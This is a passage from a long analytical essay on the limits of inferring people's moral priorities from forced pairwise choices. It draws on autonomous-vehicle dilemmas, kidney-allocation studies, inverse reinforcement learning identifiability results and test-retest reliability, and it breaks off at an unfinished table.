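A car that treats a man and a woman equally must still hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the equality option conflates impartiality with a decision rule. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define impartiality as keeping certain considerations out of a decision. Impartiality rules out considering gender, but the car still needs a decision rule to determine where it goes, such as choosing at random or always staying on course.

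These rules can all be impartial and still treat people differently. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. A random choice gives each a 50% chance of survival, while staying on course kills the woman because of where she is standing. Neither rule considers her gender, but many people would hesitate to call the second one equal treatment. Rules can also conflict with other things people want, such as saving more lives. If the car is heading for three people and could swerve into one, a coin toss gives the three no better chance than the one.

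Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. The third option was always one of three definite rules: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Each person answered all nine combinations of dilemma and rule.

Staying on course was the most popular rule. People preferred it to picking a side in 76% of answers, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating. This fits the idea that people prefer inaction mostly as a way to break ties, which would explain why that preference barely shows in the Moral Machine's averages.

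The study also bears on the dispute about wording, because most people preferred the alternating option to choosing a victim by type even though it explicitly described both killings. But support for impartiality depended heavily on the attribute. The table compares the shares of participants who chose the third option in this study and in Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

| Third option | Gender | Age |
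|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Fewer people chose the option as it became more concrete. The decline is small for gender, but for age the share falls from a large majority to a minority. In the last study, the other 59% chose to save the child. The studies used different samples, and the last was small, so wording may not account for the whole difference. Paulo and colleagues caution that their figures for age are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

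### Which answer is the deeper one?

Bigman and Gray asked people what policy self-driving cars should follow, whereas Moral Machine participants judged individual cases. A person could consistently spare a girl over an older person in one dilemma and oppose programming cars to favour the young. Cars following such a rule could misjudge people's ages, and the rule would signal to old people that their lives count for less. Neither problem arises in a Moral Machine dilemma, where the ages are certain and nobody will hear about the decision.

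Manufacturers must program cars in advance, so the policy question is closer to the real decision. But people answering an abstract question may not picture what their answer would mean. Someone who agrees that cars should ignore age might feel differently about a car that hits a four-year-old to avoid swerving into a man of 90. People may also choose equality because it is the respectable answer. An answer about policy can sound more principled without being a considered value, and none of these surveys asked people to reconsider one answer in light of the other.

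The form of a question can affect the answers even without a third option. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which one of two options did better on pollution, the criterion that people were expected to find most prominent. Of 104 people who chose directly between the options, 48% picked the less polluting one. Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make the two options equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favoured it. People seem to give extra weight to whatever stands out when they choose directly. If dilemmas work the same way, visitors might give less weight to youth when asked how many elderly women would balance one girl than when they click on one of two outcomes.

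Comparing the answers attribute by attribute is more useful than choosing one method as the best. A preference for saving more lives appears in the forced choices, on the sliders and when people can choose equal treatment, so it is probably a real priority. Most people reject unequal treatment by gender or status when given the option. Their forced choices on these attributes may be good evidence of which way they would lean, but not of how they want cars to behave. Opinion on lawfulness is divided.

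Age is the hard case because the majority answer changes with the wording. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that the two methods bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that have not yet settled. If so for age, neither answer is more fundamental, and a better-designed survey might not uncover a settled view.

### Indifference and conflict

People can also decline to choose without having any view about equality. Some don't care which option wins, while others care a great deal about both and are torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate indifference with a trolley that must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers.

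Their model keeps these apart by adding up the considerations on each side separately. In the girl's dilemma, let $s_G$ be the total weight of the considerations that favour sparing the girl and $s_W$ the total weight of those that favour the elderly woman. A person is indifferent if the two together fall below some threshold $\tau_r$:

$$s_G + s_W < \tau_r$$

If the total reaches that threshold, the person is in conflict when the two sides are too evenly matched:

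$$|s_G - s_W| < \tau_\kappa\,(s_G + s_W)$$

Otherwise they have a definite preference. The table shows three imaginary visitors, with both thresholds set at 0.25.

| $s_G$ | $s_W$ | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prefers to spare the girl |

The conflicted visitor thinks both youth and lawful crossing matter enormously. The indifferent one hardly cares about either, perhaps because only the number of lives matters to them. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the sides, which is 0.05 for both visitors. With the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, it predicts that each visitor would spare the girl 62% of the time, so the two would look identical in a record of forced choices.

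The distinction matters in practice because an indifferent person will accept either decision, while a conflicted person may find both troubling and want someone to look for another option. Economists have tried to separate the two states experimentally, for instance by letting people choose several options at once, as in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). That design penalises inconsistent choices, and it is hard to see how researchers could attach real penalties to a question about who should die.

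### How often people decline to choose

The best data on indecision come from hypothetical choices between two patients who need the same kidney. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, described each patient by age, number of child dependents and how much they drank. They gave the same 15 pairs to 60 Americans who had to choose a patient and 62 who could flip a coin instead.

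The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. The number of people who chose it ranged from 7 on one pair to 35 on another. On the pair with 35 coin flips, 54 people in the forced group had chosen one patient and 6 the other. A researcher with only the forced answers would have reported 90% agreement on a case that more than half of the second group preferred to leave to chance.

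McElfresh and colleagues used the two groups to test the common assumption that people who can't decide guess at random when they have to pick. If they do, the two groups' results should match once each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient. But the more popular patients received 83% of the votes in the group that had to pick and only 77%, counted this way, in the group that could choose a coin flip. Discarding the coin flips raised the second figure to 89%, which did not match either.

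If the groups were otherwise alike, these totals suggest that roughly 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when the coin option was unavailable. People who want to flip a coin therefore tend to favor the more popular patient, though less reliably than people who are ready to choose. The statistical test overstates its certainty because it treats each person's 15 answers as independent, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

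McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be undecided even when two patients are not equivalent. Their result rules out perfect ties as the explanation for every such case, but the patients may still seem nearly equal. In one of their examples, the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Almost everyone chooses the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most prefer to flip a coin when they can. They probably see a difference between the patients but think it is too small to decide who lives. A weighted sum cannot represent that judgment, because it lets any difference settle an otherwise equal case.

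Signs of indecision also appear when people explain their choices aloud. Flanigan and Si re-examined 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, each covering three choices between kidney patients. They looked for hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, statements that the choice was hard, and discomfort at having to make it. At least one of these appeared in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 people showed signs of indecision in two or more of their three choices. One person, choosing between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

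That remark sounds like conflict. But people also show some of the other signs when they are thinking carefully, and a person who says "I guess" may still hold a firm view by the end. So the figure of 18 out of 20 probably overstates how many people were unable to decide.

### What a coin flip can mean

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to find out why people were undecided. In a second study, 132 participants each compared 40 random pairs of patients and could flip a coin instead of choosing. Twenty-six never used the coin. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted five models of indecision to half of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. They compared these models with an ordinary logit model, a neural network and random guessing.

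| When the person flips a coin | Participants for whom this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients seem highly deserving | 22 |
| One patient seems far more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

The neural network ranked first for 30 people, but mostly by memorising the answers it was trained on. On new answers it typically did worse than random guessing.

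The models are hard to tell apart, so the table is not a reliable count of people's motives. On new answers, the best model typically assigned a probability of about 44% to the option the person chose, compared with 41% for the ordinary logit model and 33% for guessing among three options. With 20 answers per person, many of these classifications could easily be wrong. The model in which people flip a coin when one patient seems far more deserving is also a strange account of how anyone thinks, and McElfresh and colleagues say they included it only for completeness.

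The model in the last row, in which any trade-off prevents a decision, was not the best fit for anyone. People are evidently willing to weigh a patient's age against drinking or dependents much of the time. The two most successful indecision models are more consistent with the conflict that Flanigan and Si describe, in which both sides have a lot in their favour and neither is clearly ahead.

Forced answers give much less information about such motives. The model in which people hesitate between two highly deserving patients fitted best for 22 of the 106 people who used the coin, but for only one of 132 people in a separate group who had to choose. People may decide differently when they have no coin, or the researchers' assumptions about how undecided people pick may be wrong. McElfresh and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

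Some participants who choose a coin flip may be certain that a lottery is the fair way to allocate a kidney. Others may want to avoid responsibility, a motive that psychologists describe as not wanting to play God. Researchers who add only one button to the two original choices will record both of these answers, along with indecision, as the same response.

People may also reject both options because they would rather do something else. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the problem. Participants chose one of the additions about 60% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the additions were designed to ease the conflict. Still, the result shows that a choice between two options can be a poor guide to what someone would do if they had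 others, although the Moral Machine's scenarios, in which a car's brakes have failed, leave little room for compromise.

Language models have been much less willing than people to decline to choose. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) let models from 2024 and 2025 opt for a coin flip in kidney dilemmas, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with answers such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

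Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh and colleagues' participants. The models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The models saw descriptions of the patients but nothing about who was answering, so we would expect them to fail this way if indecision depends on the person as well as the case.

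### What forcing an answer costs

Experiments with people cannot show directly how much forced answers distort the estimated weights of their priorities, because nobody knows the true weights. Flanigan and Si therefore simulated people whose weights they had set. Each simulated person had five priorities, and a program tried to learn their weights by asking for choices between pairs of candidates. The program assumed that choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people followed that model except when they were indifferent or conflicted, in which case they chose in one of three other ways.

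| What the person did when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important relevant priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the program's decisions were than those based on the true weights, as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates available. On average the program decided almost as well as it could have, but its worst mistakes were serious. Its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people followed their most important priority, the program exaggerated that priority in 38 of 40 simulations. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the estimated weights usually tilted towards their own characteristics.

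Forced answers may therefore be good enough for making ordinary decisions but still misrepresent a person's priorities. The losses also need careful interpretation, because they are calculated as if the weighted sum were correct in every case, including those where the person felt unable to trade one priority against another. Flanigan and Si explicitly avoid claiming that such a person would most want the rule with the highest weighted sum.

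Researchers also tested whether a program could learn faster if people could say they were undecided. A visitor who spares the girl could value youth slightly more or far more than lawful crossing. If the visitor can't decide, the two weights must be nearly equal, which rules out a large difference in either direction.

When indecision was moderately frequent, a program that used reports of indecision nearly recovered the true weights after about 25 questions, with a total error below 0.05 out of a maximum of 2. The error fell to 0.014 after 100 questions. A program that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34, because it removed the cases in which the weights were closest. Letting people say whether they were indifferent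 or conflicted gave almost no improvement over a single "undecided" button.

Experiments on other kinds of choice give some support to the idea that forcing people to choose adds noise. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) notes that three earlier economics studies found that people's choices were significantly more consistent when they could decline to choose. Selection could explain part of this, since people who skip the hardest questions answer only the easier ones.

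The gains in learning speed also depend on people using the undecided button as the program expects. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might press it to save effort, and that the benefit could shrink if the program picked its questions less carefully. McElfresh and colleagues' results suggest that the program could also misread sincere answers. If a participant flips a coin because they think lotteries are fair, the program will wrongly infer that the patients' features nearly balance. A single button may be enough to estimate weights when everyone means the same thing by it, but researchers would probably have to ask real participants what they meant. Flanigan and Si also prove that some priorities cannot be inferred from choices between pairs of options, even with an undecided button.

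## What pairwise choices cannot identify, however many are collected

Some facts about a person's values would remain unknown even if the person answered every possible dilemma a million times. More answers reduce ordinary statistical uncertainty. If 100 independent people answer a dilemma, the margin of error on the share who choose a given option is about ten percentage points, and with 40 million people it falls below 0.02 points. But more answers can't distinguish between two accounts of what people value if both imply the same choices, equally often, in every dilemma. A quantity is identifiable only if changing it would change how often people choose some option.

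Some failures of identification are harmless. For example, choices do not reveal the overall size of a person's weights, but that size doesn't affect which option the person prefers. Researchers can fix other failures by asking about different cases, as the Moral Machine did to separate the effect of age from the effect of lane. Two results from AI research concern failures that do matter and that more dilemmas cannot fix.

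### Wanting something, or erring towards it

Computer scientists study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most researchers assume people choose well apart from some random noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Every practical model is partly wrong, because a complete account of that link would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

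One might hope to learn the behavioural model from the data too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how well it serves what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, then

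$$p(R) = \pi$$

A researcher can observe only a person's behaviour, $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner always produces $\pi$, regardless of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so collecting more choices couldn't help.

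A dilemma shows why this matters. A car is heading for two people and could swerve into one. Suppose that a visitor gives each life a weight of 0.5 and also leans towards letting the car stay on course. She may believe that steering a car into somebody is worse than letting an accident happen. Or she may have a bias towards inaction, a reluctance to intervene that she would regard as a mistake if someone pointed it out. Let $v$ be the value she places on not swerving, $b$ her bias, and $\Delta$ the number of lives lost by staying on course minus the number lost by swerving. In a Bradley-Terry model,

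$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+b-0.5\Delta)}}$$

$v$ and $b$ appear in the formula only as a sum. The table gives three visitors for whom that sum is 0.7, so all three let the car stay on course 55% of the time when two lives are at stake against one, and 43% when it is three against one. The last two columns show what each would want if she made no mistakes.

| Value on inaction ($v$) | Bias towards inaction ($b$) | Two against one | Three against one |
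|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | Stay | Swerve |
| 0 | 0.7 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 1.4 | −0.7 | Stay | Stay |

The third visitor cares a great deal about not swerving but has an urge to act that she gives in to more often than she thinks she should. We could never tell these three women apart by asking them more dilemmas with other numbers of people or other kinds of victims, even though a car would have to behave differently to serve each of them well.

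More pairwise choices can only partly settle the dispute over whether the CNI model should separate a preference for inaction from moral norms. The same is true of whether visitors' preference for executives over homeless people is an implicit bias, as Awad and colleagues suspected from the sliders. Their reading is sensible, but it assumes that the sliders reflect what visitors value more closely than their clicks do, and the clicks cannot confirm this.

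Some of the readings that fit the data are absurd. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ reproduce someone's behaviour, so does the pair $(-p, -R)$, which describes a person who wants the exact opposite and always chooses against what they want. On this reading, a visitor who spares every child wants children to die and mistakenly chooses to save them each time.

Reversed readings can be realistic, however. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls the bet, and her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win Bob's money and be going by the odds, or she may want to charm him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

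A machine that acted on the wrong reading could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if researchers assume nothing about the planner, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simpler explanations do not win

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't dismiss the visitor who wants children to die as needlessly complicated. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory when many fit the same data, but that method doesn't work here.

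They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also provide a recipe for it, since one can apply the planner to the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But three trivial pairs are hardly any longer than that program:

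- The person wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want at each moment is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants at each moment not to do what they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

All three are therefore among the simplest explanations, but we learn nothing useful about the person's values from any of them. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little complexity, because it takes only two minus signs. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, have short programs.

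They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the trivial ones. It would have to specify each bias exactly. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle what counts as an error, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle in decision theory. People gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

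This part of the case is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so even its shortest explanation can be very complicated. If people's wants and errors produce their behaviour, a program that describes those wants and errors might be the shortest one that reproduces it. One could also object that the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, simplicity could not separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial state, since "everything just happens as it does" would be a law that fits any history.

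I think these objections refute the claim that the sensible explanation must be longer. They still don't justify the inference, because the reversed explanation is almost exactly as short. Choosing between the two on simplicity would mean relying on a difference of a couple of minus signs.

### Adding assumptions, or other kinds of evidence

People guess each other's wants all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions about which wants are likely and which choices are reasonable. They call these *normative assumptions* and regard the result as an instance of David Hume's point that what ought to be can't be derived from what is. A researcher who rules out the visitor who wants children to die is making a very safe normative assumption, but one who treats reluctance to swerve as an error is making a much less safe one.

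Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few modest assumptions would be enough to infer what a biased agent wants. They simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards, each with a bias such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. They always assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that it plans nearly optimally, and in another that the researcher knows what it wants in some of the tasks.

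The results showed that learning an agent's bias could give better estimates of what the agent wants than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. That loss reflects the networks of 2019 and might be smaller now, though better networks would still need the assumptions.

In the case of the swerving car, researchers could use a separate task to measure a visitor's reluctance to act. They would need to know what she wants in that task, such as keeping as much money as possible. If she loses money by sticking with a default, they could subtract that reluctance from her answers to dilemmas. But this only works if she is as reluctant to act when lives are at stake as when money is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

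Knowing a person's bias can even help researchers infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. But experiments that Skalse and Abate review found that an inaccurate model of a person's behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred preferences, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

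Response times help with a different gap, which arises because researchers don't know the shape of the noise in people's choices. Suppose a visitor values option A slightly less than option B on average, but passing moods usually give A a small boost and occasionally count heavily against it. She will choose A most of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, prove that if response times meet a simple condition, choices reveal the preference whatever the shape of the noise. However, if a steady bias towards inaction shifts a visitor's scores just as a value would, it should speed up her answers in the same way, so response times will not separate the two.

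Researchers could also study how a person reaches a decision. If Alice were a computer program, reading its code might show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and a human brain has no labels. Asking people for their reasons is more practical, but their explanations may be wrong.

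### Priorities that judge a whole policy

Even a respondent who never makes a mistake may have priorities that her choices cannot reveal. Suppose she wants self-driving cars to spread the risk of death evenly between men and women. When she has to choose whether a car kills one man or one woman, she cannot tell which choice would serve that aim, because it depends on whom the cars kill in all the other cases.

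Flanigan and Si build their model around this problem. A *policy* $F$ specifies a decision for every possible case, and each of a person's priorities $j$ gives the whole policy a score, $u_j(F)$. To find out what a priority implies about a single case $x$, hold the decisions in all other cases fixed and compare the scores with option $y$ and with option $y'$:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F \text{ with } y \text{ at } x) - u_j(F \text{ with } y' \text{ at } x)$$

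A priority is *perfectly separable* if this difference is the same whatever the policy does elsewhere. Saving the most lives is an example, because sparing three people instead of one is the same improvement whatever happens at the next crossing. A priority is *inseparable* if the difference favours $y$ under some policies and $y'$ under others. Equality, proportional shares and equal treatment of similar people can all be inseparable. The same problem arises in committee elections, where a voter who wants a balanced group cannot judge one candidate without knowing who else will be on it.

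Flanigan and Si prove that the standard score-based models, including Bradley-Terry, are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever undecided. Any set of scores for the options in every case can be expressed as a single separable priority that adds up the scores of all the decisions in a policy. Conversely, if a person has several separable priorities, an option's score is the sum of its contributions to each priority, multiplied by the person's weight for that priority. The two descriptions imply the same answers to every question and the same best policy.

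When Kim's group or Noothigattu's group fits weights to Moral Machine answers, the model cannot represent a priority about the policy as a whole. Adding more features of the characters doesn't change this, because each feature still describes only one case.

### How equality disappears from the answers

Flanigan and Si use an example with two recipients and two goods to illustrate the problem. Suppose the goods are equally useful food parcels and the recipients are Ada, a relative of the person answering, and Bo, a stranger. A policy gives each parcel to one of them, so there are four possible policies.

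The person has two priorities, equality and family. A policy's equality score measures how well the worse-off recipient does, from 0 to 1, and its family score is the share of parcels that go to Ada. Suppose the person is mostly egalitarian, with weights of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family.

| First parcel | Second parcel | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
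| Ada | Bo | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Bo | Ada | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Bo | Bo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now a researcher asks who should get the first parcel, without mentioning the second. If the second parcel goes to Bo, giving the first to Ada raises the equality score from 0 to 1. If the second goes to Ada, giving her the first as well lowers the score from 1 to 0. Two of the four policies give the second parcel to Bo and two give it to Ada, so a person who averages over the possibilities finds that giving Ada the first parcel has no net effect on the equality score.

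The family priority favours Ada by 0.5 in either case. With a weight of 0.1, that leaves a total of 0.05 in Ada's favour, and the same is true of the second parcel, so the person leans towards Ada both times. A program that fits scores to these answers will rank giving Ada everything as the best policy. By the person's own priorities, that policy is worth 0.10, whereas sharing the parcels would be worth 0.95.

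We can infer the size of a person's lean from their choices only relative to the noise in those choices. This person's difference is only 0.05, but if the noise has a typical size of 0.1, they choose Ada 62% of the time. Someone who cared only about family would have a difference of 0.5, and with noise of size 1 would also choose Ada 62% of the time. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether someone is an egalitarian who answers carefully or a nepotist who answers carelessly.

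Flanigan and Si prove that this holds generally for priorities that cancel out in this way. However many times each question is repeated, the weight on equality could be zero or any positive number less than one. Telling the program that the person might be an egalitarian wouldn't help, because the answers contain no information about how much equality matters. Asking a million more people like this one wouldn't help either, because their answers would only show the same slight lean towards relatives more precisely.

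The cancelling also happens with three parcels. The difference equality makes to the first parcel is +2/3 if the others both go to Bo, −2/3 if they both go to Ada, and zero if they get one each, so it still averages zero. The cancelling depends on symmetry between the recipients. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas have much of this symmetry, because its program matched the young and old groups in size and sex. A visitor who mainly wanted cars to share the risk between the generations, but mildly favored the young, might well look like someone whose main concern was youth.

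Pairwise choices can fail to reveal a concern for equal treatment in the same way. Suppose one case asks whether to spare a rich man or a woman, and another asks whether to spare a poor man, otherwise identical to the rich one, or the same woman. A policy treats the two men equally if it spares both or neither. When asked only about the rich man, someone who cares most about equal treatment has a reason to spare him if the policy spares the poor man, and an equally strong reason not to if it doesn't. A slight preference for rich people could then decide both answers, and the person would spare the rich man but not the poor one. A policy fitted to those answers would violate the person's main priority.

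### How proportional shares are misread

Priorities that do not cancel out exactly leave some trace in people's answers, but the trace can be misleading. Suppose the person now has only one priority, which is that Ada should get 60% of the parcels and Bo 40%. Perhaps Ada's household is larger. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares that a policy gives them, its score is

$$u = -\big[(s_A - 0.6)^2 + (s_B - 0.4)^2\big]$$

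With two parcels, giving one to each is the closest possible match. The table shows the scores behind the person's answer about the first parcel.

| Second parcel goes to | Score if Ada gets the first | Score if Bo gets the first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | −0.02 | −0.72 | +0.70 |
| Ada | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.30 |

Leaving Ada with nothing is further from the target than leaving Bo with nothing, so the average difference is +0.20 in her favour, and the same calculation applies to the second parcel. Because the person leans towards Ada both times, the program again assigns her both parcels, a 100:0 split, even though the person wanted 60:40.

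The closer the target is to an even split, the worse the fitted policy does. If the person thinks Ada should get 51%, the policy still gives her everything, because the person leans slightly towards her. That policy scores −0.48, hardly better than the −0.52 for giving everything to Bo.

In these examples the fitted model matches the answers perfectly, so a researcher who tests it on new answers of the same kind will find nothing wrong. This limits what high accuracy can show about people's priorities. In other cases, inseparable priorities lead to answers that no score-based model fits. For example, a person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Flanigan and Si suggest that this explains some of the apparent inconsistency in people's choices, although carelessness and changes of mind could produce the same patterns.

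### What people assume about the other cases

These results depend on how people answer a question about one case when their view depends on the other cases. Flanigan and Si assume that people take every possible policy into account and treat all of them symmetrically, for example by averaging. Equality also cancels out for someone who considers only the most favourable policy for each answer. The proportionality example needs a slightly stronger assumption, because someone who considered only the least favourable policy for each answer would not lean towards Ada, and that priority would go undetected instead of being misread.

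Flanigan and Si do not test this assumption. Taken literally, it cannot be true, because the Moral Machine's roughly 26 million dilemmas allow about 2 to the power of 26 million possible policies. The assumption is more plausible as a description of someone who has no idea what happens in the other cases and so has no reason to favour either side.

Many people do have an idea of where the other parcel will go. Suppose the mostly egalitarian person assumes that relatives usually get looked after, so the other parcel will go to Ada. Equality now counts fully, favouring Bo by 0.9, while family favours Ada by 0.05. The person chooses Bo both times, and the program learns to give Bo everything, which is the worst of the four policies by the person's own standards. Equality has affected the answers this time, but the program incorrectly models it as a preference for Bo.

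People might also balance their answers as they go. On the Moral Machine, a visitor could spare the young in one dilemma and the old in the next for the sake of fairness. Awad and colleagues' comparison of different stages of a session would not have detected this, because the averages stay the same from stage to stage. A better test would be whether visitors reverse their previous choice about age more often than expected from their other answers.

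The model also leaves out policies that use chance. Someone who wants everyone to face equal risk could choose a coin toss in every case, without knowing what happens in the others, if the answer format allowed it. But an egalitarian who wants actual deaths, and not just risks, to be evenly distributed would still need to know about the other cases.

### Questions that would reveal these priorities

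The simplest remedy is to tell people what happens in the other cases. A researcher could ask some people, "The second parcel has gone to Ada. Who should get the first?" and ask others the same question with Bo's name in place of Ada's. The mostly egalitarian person would choose Bo by 0.85 in the first version and Ada by 0.95 in the second. Someone who cared only about family would choose Ada in both. Randomly assigning people to the two versions would also test whether inseparable priorities affect their answers at all, and that test is more urgent than refining the theory.

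Researchers could also ask people to choose between whole policies. A single question about whether Ada should get both parcels or share them with Bo would distinguish the egalitarian from the nepotist. For self-driving cars, people could compare summaries of how many men and women, or young and old people, would die under each policy over a year. Bigman and Gray asked which of two cars to allow on the road, which is closer to a choice between policies, but they described how the cars decided and not how the deaths would be distributed.

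Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities in words and then using their choices to estimate the weights. This would help in the proportionality example, because researchers who knew the person wanted proportional shares could correctly interpret a slight lean towards Ada. But in the equality example, researchers cannot infer the weight from the choices, so they would still need to ask about whole policies.

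None of these questions would solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. An answer about a policy is also behavior, so it too can reflect a value or a bias. Someone who chooses the policy that divides deaths evenly may believe in equality, or may just be uncomfortable ranking people. Researchers can ask which it was, but they must then decide how far to trust the reply.

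## Whether people give the same answers again

In their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows what a person would do in every situation. Researchers who use dilemmas know far less, because they usually ask each person about a case only once. To find out whether a test measures something lasting, psychologists give it to the same people twice, days or weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, called *test-retest reliability*, is close to 1 if people's second scores closely follow their first, and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

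One session can't show how often people would give the same answers again. Moral Machine visitors rarely saw the same dilemma twice, and any who did might have remembered their earlier answer. Researchers also can't judge stability from how well a session's answers fit a model. Someone who follows a rule that the model leaves out will look erratic, even if she would repeat all 13 answers next month. Someone else may fit the model perfectly because he used a simple rule that afternoon, which he may have dropped by the next day.

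AI researchers rarely check whether people give the same answers when asked again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of how people label data for AI systems, cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported test-retest reliability. One practitioner interviewed for the study said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

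### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Most were random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They expected participants to agree almost unanimously on three of the six pairs and to disagree about the other three.

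The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82, but the analysis included only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. It also excluded any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten by a decade. People who pass these filters are probably more careful than most, so a typical website visitor's answers may be less stable than the results suggest.

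For each participant and each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant made their more frequent choice}}{\text{times the participant saw the pair}}$$

Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a participant who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance.

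| Pair in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
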